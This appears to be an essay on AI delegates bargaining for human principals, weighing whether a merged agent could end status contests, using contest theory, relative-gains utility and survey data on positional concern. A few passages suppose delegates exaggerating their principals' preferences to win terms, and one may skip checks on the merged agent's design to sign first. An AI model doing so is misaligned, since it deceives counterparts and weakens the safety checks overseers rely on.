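First place cannot be split into shares, but the delegates can bargain over each principal's chance in a draw. Suppose coming first is worth 8 to Ana and 2 to Ben. In Tullock's contest, she would spend 1.28 and win with probability 0.8, and he would spend 0.32 and win with probability 0.2. Her expected net gain is 5.12, the same as from a free draw with a 0.64 chance of winning. His is 0.08, the same as from a 0.04 chance. Both therefore gain from any draw that gives Ana a chance between 0.64 and 0.96, which Fearon calls the bargaining range. Either delegate can accept lower odds than its principal would have had in the contest, because the draw saves what its principal would have spent competing.

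Fearon considers three reasons why rational rivals might miss such a deal. The one he finds least convincing is that the prize is indivisible, because rivals can pay each other, link the prize to other issues, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts and avoid wars. A dispute over who should take the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War. The two candidates could in principle have reigned in alternate years, but convention and domestic politics made that unthinkable. Delegates may be freer of such conventions. A merged agent that maximises a weighted sum has no reason to toss a coin, but the delegates can draw lots before they build it.

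The second obstacle is commitment. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise of peace. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to rivals developing AI and considers commitment problems an especially important source of pre-emptive war. Merging is a strong answer to this problem because neither side keeps separate resources with which to break the deal. But delegates that could make a binding agreement next year may still have a reason to strike this year, so the merger has to happen early enough.

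The merged agent also may not control everything that matters. It can hold Ben's savings, but his delegate can't fully commit him to stop practising the piano if he can carry on in secret. A truce over money is therefore easier to enforce than one over talent or charm, unless the principals accept some supervision of their own behaviour.

I think private information is the obstacle most likely to remain. Rivals know things about their own strength and determination that others don't, and they can get better terms by exaggerating. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a clearer idea of its own army's quality. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained its war plan, the plan would have been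 less likely to work.

Delegates could avoid part of this dilemma by showing their plans to a jointly built agent that reveals only the terms of a deal. Verifying how much a principal cares about winning is harder. Suppose first place is again worth 10 to both Ana and Ben. Ben would accept any draw that gave him more than a 0.25 chance of first place. If he convinces Ana's delegate that first place is worth 20 to him, he appears to have a two-thirds chance of winning a contest, and his delegate can hold out for a chance of at least 0.44 in the draw. His own delegate may not know that he is exaggerating.

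Both delegates can exaggerate their chances a little and still reach a deal, because each saves by avoiding the contest. In this model, someone who would win with probability p should accept any draw that gives them a chance above p². Two delegates who each claim a 0.7 chance of winning can therefore settle on an even draw, but two who each claim 0.9 cannot. Fearon follows Harsanyi in assuming that rational agents with the same information will agree about the odds, but they may disagree if their priors differ, as in Dai's example of the safe.

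### Rank that has to be won

Fearon's argument has an exception for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. A similar exception applies to people who want to win a contest and would not value the same rank if it were given to them. For example, a coin toss that made Ana the chess club's champion would not make her a better player than Ben.

How far this limits a merger depends on how a society awards status. *The Equilibrium Distribution of Income and the Market for Status* (Becker, Murphy and Werning, 2003) shows that an economy in which people can buy status positions works the same way as one with a "status good" and a social norm of looking up to those who consume more of it. In such a society, delegates can raise someone's rank by giving them more of the good. They can't do this if the norm is to admire people who play chess well, and they may not be able to if the norm is to admire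 people who earned their money.

The delegates can still limit how much the rivals spend on competing. In the basic Tullock contest, the odds of winning depend only on the ratio of the rivals' spending, so if Ana and Ben both cut theirs from 2.5 to 0.25, each still has an even chance. Each then expects a net 4.75, nearly as much as from a coin toss, and the winner has still won a real contest. For chess players, the agreement might cap hours of training or money spent on coaches.

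Cutting both rivals' efforts by the same proportion doesn't suit every contest. In another model that Corchón discusses, the odds depend on the difference between the rivals' efforts. If the stronger player would normally train for 20 hours a week and the weaker for 10, cutting both by nine tenths reduces the difference from ten hours to one. The result becomes less certain, so the stronger player's delegate would want different limits or a head start.

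For some people, even fair limits on a contest would make winning worth less. A mountaineer may value being first up a peak partly because the climb was long and dangerous, and an agreement that made it easier would take away some of what they wanted. The climber doesn't see that effort and danger as waste, so the delegates have no reason to reduce them.

### Contests that produce something useful

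Rivalry can also benefit people who take no part in it. The economist Roger Congleton examined this in *Efficient status seeking* (1989), which *Some status games are worth playing* summarises. Scientists who compete for glory leave behind knowledge that others can use, while climbers who do the same do little for anyone else. Rival donors may pay for a hospital wing, and rival patrons for paintings that outlast them.

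Suppose Ana and Ben in the first example are scientists who each put 2.5 units of effort into competing, and each unit is worth 1.5 to other people. Outsiders then gain 7.5 from the contest, while the rivals use up 5. A truce would benefit Ana and Ben but harm everyone else by more, and if only their two delegates are bargaining, they have good reason to agree to it. If the merger also includes the outsiders' delegates, the merged delegate can weigh the lost discoveries and may keep the contest or even enlarge the prize. Corchón similarly argues that a planner who cares about social welfare would stop many fights over monopoly rights but might subsidise competition in research.

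The merged agent could also stop the contest and pay for the research directly. *Social status and economic performance* (1998) suggests that societies use status to reward activities, such as basic research, for which markets work badly. The merged agent might be able to reward this work with money instead. But if Ana makes discoveries only because she wants to outdo Ben, a salary may not lead her to make the same ones.

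It is harder to say how much useful innovation comes from competition over consumer goods. *On Positional Consumption and Technological Innovation* (Bernardino and Araújo, 2010) describes a dispute about this. Friedrich Hayek argued that the luxuries of a few pay for experiments that eventually benefit many, and Kashdan and Klein used his argument against Frank's proposal to tax high consumption. Frank replied that the tax would shift money from consumption to investment, which also produces innovation. Bernardino and Araújo add that the effect depends on what people compete over. Competition to own the best-performing car can improve cars, while competition over brand names may only keep prices high. And if people value a new perfume only because it makes them smell better than others, improving it adds nothing to total well-being. Bernardino and Araújo simulate how fast such competition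 produces innovations but don't measure whether these make people better off, so the simulation can't settle the dispute.

People can also seek status in useful or wasteful ways. *The Importance of Social Status in a Rent-Seeking Society* (2024) models people who can produce more wealth or fight over existing wealth. Whether a stronger desire for status encourages production or fighting depends on the number of contestants, the security of property rights and how much production the fighting displaces. A merged agent that protected everyone's agreed share would make it harder to gain status by taking wealth from others, but people could still gain it by producing more.

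Markets may reduce some of the costs of status contests without a merger. Tarko (2026), in *Polycentric status contests*, classifies positional goods to explain why competition for some is worse than for others, and models how suppliers respond when the prices of these goods change. The model predicts that markets tend to break up the worst status hierarchies into competing ones, eliminate some positional goods, and turn the most damaging contests into more beneficial contests for prestige. If this is right, the contests that delegates would face without a merger may become less wasteful over time, so a merger would save less.

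Tarko also argues that governments often prop up monopolistic status hierarchies. A truce among delegates could do the same if it fixed everyone's rank permanently. In Hopkins and Kornienko's game, for example, a permanent agreement to keep the present order would save everyone money but prevent a poor person with good prospects from rising. That person's delegate would favor a ranking that changes with incomes, or would count the lost chance to rise as a drawback of the deal.

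## How caring about relative standing shrinks the gain from a deal

When Ana and Ben call off a contest, they can share the resources they would have spent on it. If they cared only about their own wealth, both would welcome any share of the savings. But if Ana also minds how much Ben has, his share makes the deal less valuable to her.

How much this matters depends on which status goal they have. If they care only about their order and about money for its own sake, an equal split of the savings suits both. A wish for a larger gap is harder to deal with. A simple version of it gives Ana and Ben the utilities

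u₁ = x₁ − a₁x₂ and u₂ = x₂ − a₂x₁,

where x₁ is Ana's wealth and x₂ is Ben's. Each person's relative weight, a, measures how much they mind the other having one more pound, compared with the value of one more pound of their own.

Suppose a deal saves Ana and Ben £2 each. If both relative weights are 0.5, Ana gains 2 from her own savings and loses 1 because of Ben's, so she gains 1 overall, and so does Ben. If both weights are 1, neither gains anything. If both are 1.5, each loses 1, so both delegates would turn down the deal even though it saves both people money.

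### When both can gain

The delegates don't have to split the savings equally. Ana gains if her part is more than a₁ times Ben's, which means that her share of the total must be above a₁/(1 + a₁). Ben's share must likewise be above a₂/(1 + a₂). The delegates can meet both demands only if the two minimum shares add up to less than the whole:

a₁/(1 + a₁) + a₂/(1 + a₂) < 1.

Multiplying out the fractions and cancelling reduces this to

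a₁a₂ < 1.

Both people can gain from shared savings if and only if this condition holds. The condition does not depend on the size of the savings, so a larger deal can increase the gains, but it cannot create them for two people whose weights on relative standing are too high.

Because the condition depends on the product of the two weights, a principal who cares very little about relative wealth can still reach a deal with one who cares a lot. Suppose Ana's weight is 3 and Ben's is 0. Ana needs more than three quarters of the savings, and Ben will accept any positive share. If they have £4 to share and Ana takes £3.20, she gains 3.2 − 3 × 0.8 = 0.8, and Ben also gains 0.8. A deal is possible as long as Ben's weight is below a third. If it is 0.5, the product is 1.5 and no division suits both.

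When the product of the two relative weights is exactly 1, u₁ equals −a₁u₂, so anything that pleases one person displeases the other. But the product can only reach 1 if at least one of them has an unusual goal. Suppose Ana values each pound she owns at 1 and each pound of her lead over Ben at k, so that her utility is x₁ + k(x₁ − x₂). Dividing this by 1 + k doesn't change her preferences, so her relative weight is k/(1 + k). That is 0.5 if k is 1 and 0.9 if k is 9, but it never reaches 1. Her weight would be 1 if she cared only about the lead, and above 1 if she would give up a pound to make Ben lose a pound. If Ana and Ben both place some value on wealth apart from the lead, and neither is spiteful in this way, their delegates can always find a division that suits both.

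The gains may still be too small to justify merging. With weights of 0.9, a deal that saves Ana and Ben £2 each is worth only as much to Ana as gaining 20p while Ben gains nothing. If she would pay £1 to keep control of her own assets, her delegate should refuse to merge on those terms.

The minimum share of the savings each person needs also depends on how they measure the gap between them. Suppose Ana has £100 and Ben has £50, and each compares percentage gains instead of pounds, giving the other's gain a weight of 0.5. For small savings, both can still gain only if the product of the weights is below 1. But an extra pound raises Ben's wealth by 2% and Ana's by only 1%, so she needs more than half the savings to gain at all, while he needs just over a fifth. The richer person's delegate would therefore reject an equal split.

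Minimum shares give delegates another reason to exaggerate. If Ana's weight is 0.5, she needs a third of the savings, but if her delegate can convince Ben's that it is 3, it can ask for more than three quarters. Alberti and colleagues model a game like this, in which players choose how positional to be purely to get more for themselves. If Ben's weight really is 0.5, he also needs a third, so Ana's exaggeration would make a deal seem impossible.

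Ben's delegate may not be able to check Ana's claim by looking at what she buys. *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* (Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues, 2011) shows that some people who envy or pity others still behave in a competitive market exactly like people who care only about themselves. This is true of people whose ranking of their own possible purchases does not depend on what anyone else has. If Ana is one of them, her shopping records contain no information about her relative weight. The result does not cover competition over visible goods, where what others buy affects what each person wants to buy.

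### Destroying wealth together

If a₁a₂ is above 1, Ana and Ben can both gain by having less. For example, if both weights are 1.5 and each person loses £2, each gains 3 from the other's loss and loses 2 from their own, so both are better off by 1.

A merged agent that gives their utilities equal weight w would maximise

w(x₁ − 1.5x₂) + w(x₂ − 1.5x₁) = −0.5w(x₁ + x₂),

which is highest when neither of them has anything. The agent would therefore burn all their wealth, and both delegates would approve. Slightly unequal weights don't prevent this. If the two weights add up to 1, the agent burns everything as long as Ana's is between 0.4 and 0.6. Above 0.6 it gives everything to Ana, and below 0.4 it gives everything to Ben, which the other delegate would never accept.

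In practice, another want would probably stop the burning. Suppose each person also enjoys what wealth buys, and this adds four times the square root of their own wealth to their utility. If they start with £100 each, the agent burns £84 of each fortune and stops. At £16, an extra pound adds 1.5 to its owner's utility and, through envy, takes 1.5 from the other person's, so the relative weight has in effect fallen to 1.

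Dufwenberg and colleagues' 2009 version of their paper contains a similar case, which they call the "Hateful Society". Two identical people each have the utility

own well-being − 2 × the other's well-being,

where well-being comes from consuming two goods. Leaving all the goods unused is Pareto efficient, because nobody can then gain unless the other loses.

A rule against destroying goods would not solve the problem. Suppose there is one unit of bread and one of wine, and a person's well-being is the square root of their bread plus the square root of their wine. If each person gets half of both, each has a well-being of about 1.41 and a utility of about −1.41. If one gets all the bread and the other all the wine, each person's well-being falls to 1 but their utility rises to −1. A merged agent would still choose the second split, because it maximizes utility rather than well-being.

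Dufwenberg and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition called social monotonicity. It requires that, whatever people already have, any additional goods can be shared out in a way that makes everyone better off. For Ana and Ben this means a₁a₂ < 1, but the condition also covers larger groups, many goods and nonlinear utility functions.

If social monotonicity holds, every Pareto-efficient allocation is also efficient when judged only by people's own consumption. If an allocation is wasteful by that standard, everyone's well-being from their own consumption can be raised at once, and social monotonicity ensures that some division of those gains leaves everyone better off even after they compare themselves with the others. A merged agent serving such people would therefore have no reason to burn wealth or misallocate bread and wine, though their status goals could affect who gets more.

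The condition is fairly easy to satisfy. Dufwenberg and colleagues apply it to several models of fairness, including one by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt in which people dislike gaps in either direction, and dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead. Raising everyone's well-being by the same amount leaves the gaps unchanged, so it makes everyone better off however much they dislike being behind. Daniel Benjamin's *Social Preferences and the Efficiency of Bilateral Exchange* uses a related condition for deals between two people, called joint monotonicity. It requires that there is always some way to give both people more that both prefer to what they have.

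Some envy can be satisfied without harming anyone. Ana may mind what Ben could buy, regardless of what he actually buys. Dufwenberg and colleagues point out that if one person wants to limit other people's choices and the others care only about their own consumption, removing options the others would not have chosen pleases that person and harms nobody. A merged agent could easily do this if Ben doesn't value having the options.

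### Blocs

Suppose that n principals each compare themselves with the average of the others. If Ana's relative weight is a, her utility is her own wealth minus a times that average. By the same reasoning as before, she needs more than a/(n − 1 + a) of the savings to gain from the deal. Everyone can gain if these minimum shares add up to less than 1, which is always true when the average weight is below 1. A few people with high weights are then not much of an obstacle. In a group of 100, someone with a weight of 3 needs about 3% of the savings, or roughly three times an equal share.

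But a group of three or more can also split up. Suppose that Ana, Ben and a third principal, Cara, have 10 each and all have a weight of 1. If a deal between Ana and Ben raises each of them to 11, Ana is 1 above Cara and level with Ben, so her utility rises by

1 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

Ben also gains 0.5, while Cara loses 1 even though she has lost no money. If all three rise to 11, nobody gains. Ana and Ben therefore have a reason to merge but no reason to include Cara.

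A pair can gain from merging even when the relative weights are so high that a merger of everyone would do harm. If the weights are 1.5, Ana and Ben each gain 0.25 when only they rise to 11, but all three people lose 0.5 each when they rise together. With low weights, everyone gains from rising together, but each member of a pair still gains more. If the weights are 0.5, each member gains 0.75 in a pair and 0.5 in a merger of all three.

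Similar problems arise when people care only about their rank. *Games of status* (Shubik, 1971) examines games in which players maximise only their status. *Games of Status and Wealth and Status Part II* (Quint and Shubik, 1997) defines a game of status as one whose outcomes are orderings of the players, each of whom wants to rank as high as possible. *Games of Status* (Quint and Shubik, 2001) includes some versions, but not all, in which a coalition can assign ranks to people outside it.

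If any two of three players can decide the order, no order is stable, because the two players below the leader can both move up by agreeing to put the leader last. Suppose Ana is first, Ben second and Cara third. Ben and Cara can agree to put Ben first, Cara second and Ana last. Cara and Ana can then do the same thing to Ben.

### The majority game and the empty core

The three-person majority game in von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* has the same structure. Each player names one of the other two. If two players name each other, they win half a unit each and the third player loses one unit. Otherwise nobody wins or loses. Ana, Ben and Cara gain and lose these same amounts when their weights are 1 and two of them rise to 11.

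The players can also bargain over how a winning pair shares its unit. Suppose Ana and Ben have agreed to take half each, which leaves Cara with −1. Cara can offer Ben 0.7 and keep 0.3, which both of them prefer. Ana, now left with −1, can offer Cara 0.6 and keep 0.4. Ben can then offer Ana 0.5 and keep 0.5, which returns them to the original agreement.

Game theorists describe such instability using the core, the set of outcomes that no group of players can improve on by making a deal among themselves. In the majority game the core is empty. Any pair can secure a total of 1, so each of the three pairs would have to get at least 1 in a core outcome. Adding up the three pairs counts each player twice, so the three players together would have to get at least 1.5. But their combined total is always zero, because one side wins what the other loses.

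Von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed a different kind of solution, one version of which consists of the three outcomes in which a pair shares its winnings equally. A player who demands more than half is easy to replace, because the player left out will join for less. This gives some reason to expect equal shares within the pair, but it doesn't determine which pair will form.

Real mergers differ from the majority game because they can create savings for everyone. Suppose that a pair saves s₂ per member, a merger of all three saves s₃ per member, and everyone's relative weight is a. A pair together gains 2s₂(1 − a/2), and all three together gain 3s₃(1 − a). Counting the pairs as before, the core contains an outcome only if

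s₃(1 − a) ≥ s₂(1 − a/2).

With weights of 0.5, a merger of all three people is safe from defections only if it saves at least 1.5 times as much per person as a merger of two. With weights of 0.8 it has to save at least three times as much, and with weights of 1 no amount is enough. So two people can find a deal whenever a₁a₂ < 1, but low weights do not ensure that three people can find one that is safe from defections.

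The savings from a complete merger may well outweigh the members' wish to have somebody to look down on. If Ana and Ben merge without Cara, they still have to compete with her, whereas a merger of all three ends the contest. But adding a millionth member to a group of 999,999 may save hardly anything per person, so the existing members may prefer to leave that person out.

### Would binding mergers stop the reshuffling?

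In the majority game, Ben can leave one partner for another until a merged agent controls his assets. If Ana and Ben merge first, Cara can no longer tempt Ben away with a better offer, because any new deal has to suit the agent that serves them both.

This stops the endless bargaining, but it gives the delegates a reason to hurry. In the example with weights of 1, being in the first pair is worth 1.5 more than being left out. A delegate might therefore accept a poor share, or skip some of the checks on the new agent's design, to sign before the others do. All three could promise in advance to merge only as a group, but any two would gain by breaking that promise, so the promise would have to be binding too.

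Hyndman and Ray (2007), in *Coalition Formation with Binding Agreements*, study agreements that can change only if everyone who signed them consents. They show that bargaining always eventually reaches an efficient result if a group's payoff does not depend on what outsiders do. They also prove a general efficiency result for three players whose deals affect outsiders.

An efficient outcome may still leave Cara worse off than she was at the start. With weights of 1, the outcome in which only Ana and Ben have merged is already efficient, since they would lose the pleasure of being ahead of Cara if they admitted her. With weights of 0.5, a further deal is possible. The merger of Ana and Ben left each of them better off by 0.75 and Cara worse off by 0.5. If admitting her saves one more unit, the three could end up with 11.3, 11.3 and 10.4. Compared with the start, Ana and Ben would then be better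 off by 0.875 each, and Cara worse off by only 0.25. All three delegates should agree, because everyone is better off than when Cara was outside. She would still be less happy than before any mergers, even though she would be richer.

The outcome can be worse with four players. According to *Coalition formation with binding agreements*, some four-player games have inefficient results wherever the players start, even though their agreements are permanent, as long as they base their choices only on the current situation and not on its history. This may happen because one group's deal affects other people's fallbacks. Bloch and Gomes, in *Contracting with externalities and outside options*, find that bargaining is efficient, apart from failures of coordination, when each player's fallback doesn't depend on what the others do. When it does, every equilibrium in which players ignore history may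 be inefficient. Status goals create that dependence, because Cara's fallback gets worse whenever Ana and Ben merge, even if they never touch her property.

The bargaining procedure also matters. De Clippel and Serrano (2008) discuss a procedure by Eric Maskin under which everyone ends up in one coalition if coalitions harm outsiders or leave them unaffected. The outcome can be inefficient if coalitions benefit outsiders, as when a few countries pay for clean air that everyone breathes. Envy therefore favors a single coalition more than public spirit does, because nobody who cares about relative wealth wants to stay outside while others get richer.

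In Montero's *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities* (2021), chance decides who makes each offer. If everyone merges without delay, the players' expected payoffs must lie in the core of a related game, in which each coalition's value is what it would get in equilibrium. In the example with weights of 0.5, a merger of all three delegates saves no more per person than a pair does, so the core is empty and the three would not all merge at once. Gomes's *Multilateral contracting with externalities* lets players renegotiate their contracts over time and finds no delays when a contract among everyone is efficient. Because the outcome can depend on the bargaining rules, a society that wanted everyone to merge would have good reason to settle those rules before the delegates began making offers.

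### The argument over relative gains between states

Political scientists have discussed a similar obstacle to cooperation between countries. Liberal institutionalists held that international institutions can help states work together even though no government stands above them. Joseph Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that they had misunderstood the realist theory they meant to answer. In his account, states with no government above them worry about losing ground to one another, so a state may turn down a deal that would bring it large gains if its partner would gain even more. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) sets out and criticises this account.

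Grieco wrote a state's utility as

V − k(W − V),

where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. This is the same as the wish for a lead described earlier, so the relative weight is k/(1 + k) and always stays below 1. Two states with such utilities can therefore always find a division of joint gains that suits both, provided they can pay each other.

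In Lieshout's example, one state gains 25 and its partner gains 60. If k, the weight the first state puts on the gap, is 0.7, its utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it accepts the deal. If k is 0.8, its utility is −3 and it refuses, but a payment of 1.2 from its partner would change its mind. Grieco's formula therefore gives states a reason to bargain harder over the terms, but not to refuse every deal in which a partner gains more.

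Lieshout also objects that Grieco neglects what happens if there is no deal. A state facing destruction by an enemy will join an alliance even if its ally benefits far more. The same applies to a delegate whose principal has a bad fallback. Ana may hate to see Ben gain, but she can still prefer a merger that favours him if Cara would otherwise take everything from both of them.

Robert Powell argued in 1991 that states may worry about relative gains even if they want only to do well themselves, because a partner could use its larger gain against them. Suppose a deal gives Ana 2 and Ben 4, and his lead would let him seize 3 from her by force. If he would lose 1 by using force, he will do it and leave her worse off than before the deal, so she should refuse. If he would lose 4, he won't try, and she can accept. Her goals are the same in both cases, but her decision depends on how much Ben would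 lose by using force.

A merger could remove this obstacle, along with any other desire for relative wealth as a means to safety. Much of countries' worry about relative gains may come from fear, so that worry is weak evidence that status goals would block a merger.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) recommends Powell's work and raises a further difficulty with the debate. In 1993 China and India agreed to respect the existing situation on their disputed border. Both gained from the goodwill that followed, but India still had less land than it wanted and China kept what it held. Gains from dividing a fixed thing are relative because a larger share for one side leaves less for the other, however the two sides feel about each other. Ana and Ben would haggle over their savings even if both relative weights were zero, so hard bargaining by a delegate does not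 show that its principal has a status goal.

Relative concerns can also make cheating more tempting. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 4 if they both cooperate and 2 if neither does, while someone who cheats a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. Without relative concerns, neither wants to cheat a partner who cooperates, because 4 is more than 3. With weights of 0.5, each subtracts half of the other's payoff, so mutual cooperation is worth 4 − 2 = 2 to each, while cheating is still worth 3 because the other gets nothing. A merger removes the temptation to cheat. Both delegates have a reason to merge as long as the weights are below 1, because each still does better when both cooperate than when neither does.

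Duncan Snidal accepted in 1991 that relative gains hinder cooperation between two states, but argued that the problem shrinks when there are more of them. The earlier formula helps to explain why. If two members of a group of n each gain 1 from a deal, and everyone compares themselves with the average of the others, each of the two gains

1 − a/(n − 1).

Suppose two members of a group make a deal that gives each of them a gain of 1, and each judges the deal by their own gain minus the average gain of the other members, with a weight of 1 on that average. The deal is then worth zero to each partner in a group of two, 0.5 in a group of three and 0.9 in a group of eleven. In a large group, one partner's gain barely affects the average, and both partners move ahead of everyone else.

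Adding participants makes it easier for some members to make deals and form blocs, but it does not make a merger of everyone easier. If all n members gain 1, each is better off by 1 − a, however large the group is.

Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, disputes Snidal's conclusion, arguing that his analysis relies on two inaccurate assumptions. It certainly matters whether people compare themselves with an average. If Ana compares herself only with Ben, a million other principals make no difference to how much she minds his gains. If she minds each rival's wealth separately, every new rival makes a shared gain worth less to her. With a weight of 0.1 on each of ten rivals, a deal that gives everybody an extra pound is worth nothing to her, and with an eleventh rival she would rather nobody got it.

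## How much people care about rank: surveys, experiments and happiness data

Ana and Ben can both gain from a deal only if their relative weights are low enough, so much depends on how high real people's weights are. Economists have mostly tried to measure these weights by asking people to choose between imaginary societies. They often report the result as a "degree of positionality", the share of the benefit from a little extra income that comes from improved standing rather than from the income itself.

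In the simplest formula, the degree of positionality is the same number as the relative weight. Suppose Ana compares her income x with the average income of other people, m, so that her utility is x − am. This can be rewritten as

(1 − a)x + a(x − m).

If Ana gets one more pound and nobody else does, the first term rises by 1 − a and the second by a. Her utility therefore rises by 1, and a is the share that comes from standing. As before, someone with a weight of 1 cares only about the gap, and someone with a higher weight would accept a loss to make others lose the same amount.

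Other studies use ratios instead of gaps, with utility equal to

x^(1 − γ) × (x/m)^γ.

Here γ is the weight on a percentage rise in other people's average income. For someone who earns the average, a and γ are equivalent when changes are small.

### Choosing between imaginary societies

In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey in which American students chose between two worlds with the same prices. In one they would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and in the other they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Nearly half (48%) preferred the first world, though they need not have cared only about rank. Choosing it costs a person $50,000 and lowers everyone else's income by $175,000, so it makes sense for anyone who dislikes others earning an extra dollar more than 50/175 (about 0.29) times as much as they like earning one themselves. The students cared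 most about relative standing in questions about their own attractiveness or praise from a supervisor, and least in questions about holidays.

A single question can only show whether a person's concern for rank is above or below one cut-off, so Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala (2002), in *Measuring Future Grandparents' Preferences for Equality and Relative Standing*, asked Swedish students to make a series of choices. The students chose for an imaginary grandchild, which was meant to keep their own circumstances from influencing their answers. One choice was between a society where the grandchild would earn $2,500 a month and the average was $3,000, and one where the grandchild would earn $2,300 and the average was $2,000. Most students cared about relative income, but in most cases they also cared about absolute income.

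The same study found that, because people care about their standing, an extra pound for a fairly well-off person can lower the sum of everyone's utilities. The pound adds little to that person's utility but raises the average with which everyone else compares themselves. A merged agent that maximises this sum would rather the pound disappeared than stayed with its owner, though it could usually do better by giving the pound to someone poorer.

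*How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2001) used this method with 325 students at the University of Costa Rica. In society A, the grandchild would earn 300,000 colones a month (about $1,000) and the average income was 360,000. In society B, the average was 240,000, and the grandchild's income fell in seven steps from 300,000 to 200,000. The lower the income at which a student still chose society B, the more weight they placed on relative income.

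After dropping the 13.5% of students who gave inconsistent answers, Alpizar and colleagues estimated a mean weight of 0.40 for gaps and 0.45 for ratios. But few students were near the mean. About 44% had a weight below 0.125, and 31% chose society B every time. The first group includes 22% who preferred society A even when the grandchild would earn the same in both. Perhaps they thought it was better to live among richer people.

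The 31% are the most likely to obstruct a merger, but the study cannot show how many of them have a weight (γ) above 1. In the last choice, the grandchild earns five sixths of the average in either society, so someone who cares about the ratio of the grandchild's income to the average should choose B only if γ is at least 1. But B reduces the grandchild's shortfall from 60,000 to 40,000 colones, so someone who cares about the size of that gap should choose B if γ is above 0.83. Some of these students may therefore place a little value on extra wealth for everyone, while others would pay to prevent it.

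The mean also depends on a guess about this group's weights. For the gap version, Alpizar and colleagues gave everyone in it a weight of 0.95. If their true weights averaged 1.5, the overall mean would be about 0.57 instead of 0.40.

Few of the students seem to have cared mainly about whether the grandchild was above or below the average. Someone with that goal would accept 245,000 colones in society B, where the average is 240,000, but would reject the next offer of 220,000. Only 8% switched at that point.

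### Cars, holidays and working hours

People seem to care more about their standing in some goods than in others. The mean weights in Costa Rica were about 0.5 for cars and housing, and just under 0.4 for holidays and insurance. *Do You Enjoy Having More than Others?* (Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, 2007) reports a survey of a random sample of Swedes, which found that income and cars were highly positional on average, while leisure and car safety were not.

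The weights for holidays and insurance in Costa Rica are surprisingly high. About half the students chose the positional option for holidays at a cut-off of 0.25, compared with 20% in Solnick and Hemenway's survey at the same cut-off. Alpizar and colleagues suggest that surveys may exaggerate concern about such goods, because respondents learn exactly how much insurance everyone else has, which they rarely know in ordinary life.

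A larger survey found less concern about relative income. In *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) asked 1,552 people in Germany whether they would rather have €3,000 a month while others had €2,000, or €4,000 while others had €6,000. About a third chose the lower income. The share choosing the relative advantage was 25.3% for leisure and 16.4% for debt. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose the relative advantage than the absolute one.

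These surveys are easier to compare if one works out the lowest weight that would justify choosing the smaller income:

| Survey | People asked | Weight needed | Share choosing the smaller income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solnick and Hemenway | American students | 0.29 | 48% |
| Alpizar and colleagues | Costa Rican students | 0.25 | 52% |
| Alpizar and colleagues | Costa Rican students | 0.83 | 31% |
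| Behringer and colleagues | Adults in Germany | 0.25 | 33% |

The German figure is probably the best guide to a general population, since it comes from adults of all ages. It may be slightly too low, because Behringer and colleagues suspect that people short of money chose the higher income out of need. But their question cannot distinguish a weight of 0.3 from a weight of 3.

In *Keeping Up by Working More*, Obst (2025) asked university students in Germany to choose between more money and more leisure for a future relative who worked 35 hours a week for €26,000 a year. The relative could have either €4,000 more or five fewer hours. When half of the relative's colleagues took the money and half took the time, 47% of the students chose the money. When the choice applied to the relative and all the colleagues, so that nobody could get ahead, 36% did. Some students may have chosen shorter hours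 for the whole group because they thought it would be good for the others, but the difference is what one would expect if people work partly to keep up.

The effect was strongest when the extra money would go on clothing and shoes, food, education, health or a private pension. Hardly anyone can see a colleague's pension, so showing off does not fully explain the effect. The students also rated how visible each kind of spending was and how much having less than others would be a practical disadvantage. Obst found that neither rating predicted where the effect would be strongest.

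### Doubts about imaginary choices

Nobody loses money by giving a careless answer about an imaginary society. Alpizar and colleagues suggest that some students saved effort by always choosing the higher income or always choosing the higher standing. Others may have wanted to see themselves as people who care about status, or as people who don't. Either habit would produce the two peaks in the results. When the researchers removed students who gave the same answer for every good, the mean weights on standing (using ratios) were about 0.6 for cars and housing and 0.38 for holidays and insurance. So students with extreme answers don't account for all of the concern for standing, though the size of the high-weight group is less certain.

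Behringer and colleagues found that people who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose the relative advantage for everything except debt. For most items, this held after the researchers accounted for people's satisfaction with their income and leisure, their views about hard work, and their concern for the environment. This is some evidence that the answers reflect comparison with others, but both the choices and the habit of comparing are self-reported.

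People may also prefer a higher relative income because of what it gets them, such as the school places that Frank emphasised. Researchers usually tell respondents that prices are the same in both societies, but respondents may still assume that someone with an above-average income gets the house near the good school. If so, they care less about rank for its own sake than the surveys suggest.

Spending data record real choices instead of imaginary ones. In *Habits and Envy*, Drechsel-Grau and Schmid (2013) studied American households from 1999 to 2009 and found that their spending responded substantially to changes in the spending of households they were likely to see as richer. But the finding doesn't show whether people wanted to match those households for its own sake.

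### Paying more when others are shut out

Imas and Madarász used real purchases to test a more specific motive, the enjoyment of owning what others want but can't have. In their model, the value of owning something is a person's own taste for it plus α times the amount by which someone who can't have it wants it more. Suppose Ana's taste for a painting is 4 and Ben's is 10. If α is 0.5 and Ana owns the painting, it is worth 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 to her.

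This motive makes trade less valuable. Without it, Ana and Ben would gain 6 between them if he bought the painting. They would gain only 3 with α at 0.5, and 0.6 with α at 0.9. With α at 1 or above, there would be no gain. A relative weight on wealth has the same threshold, although α measures a different feeling.

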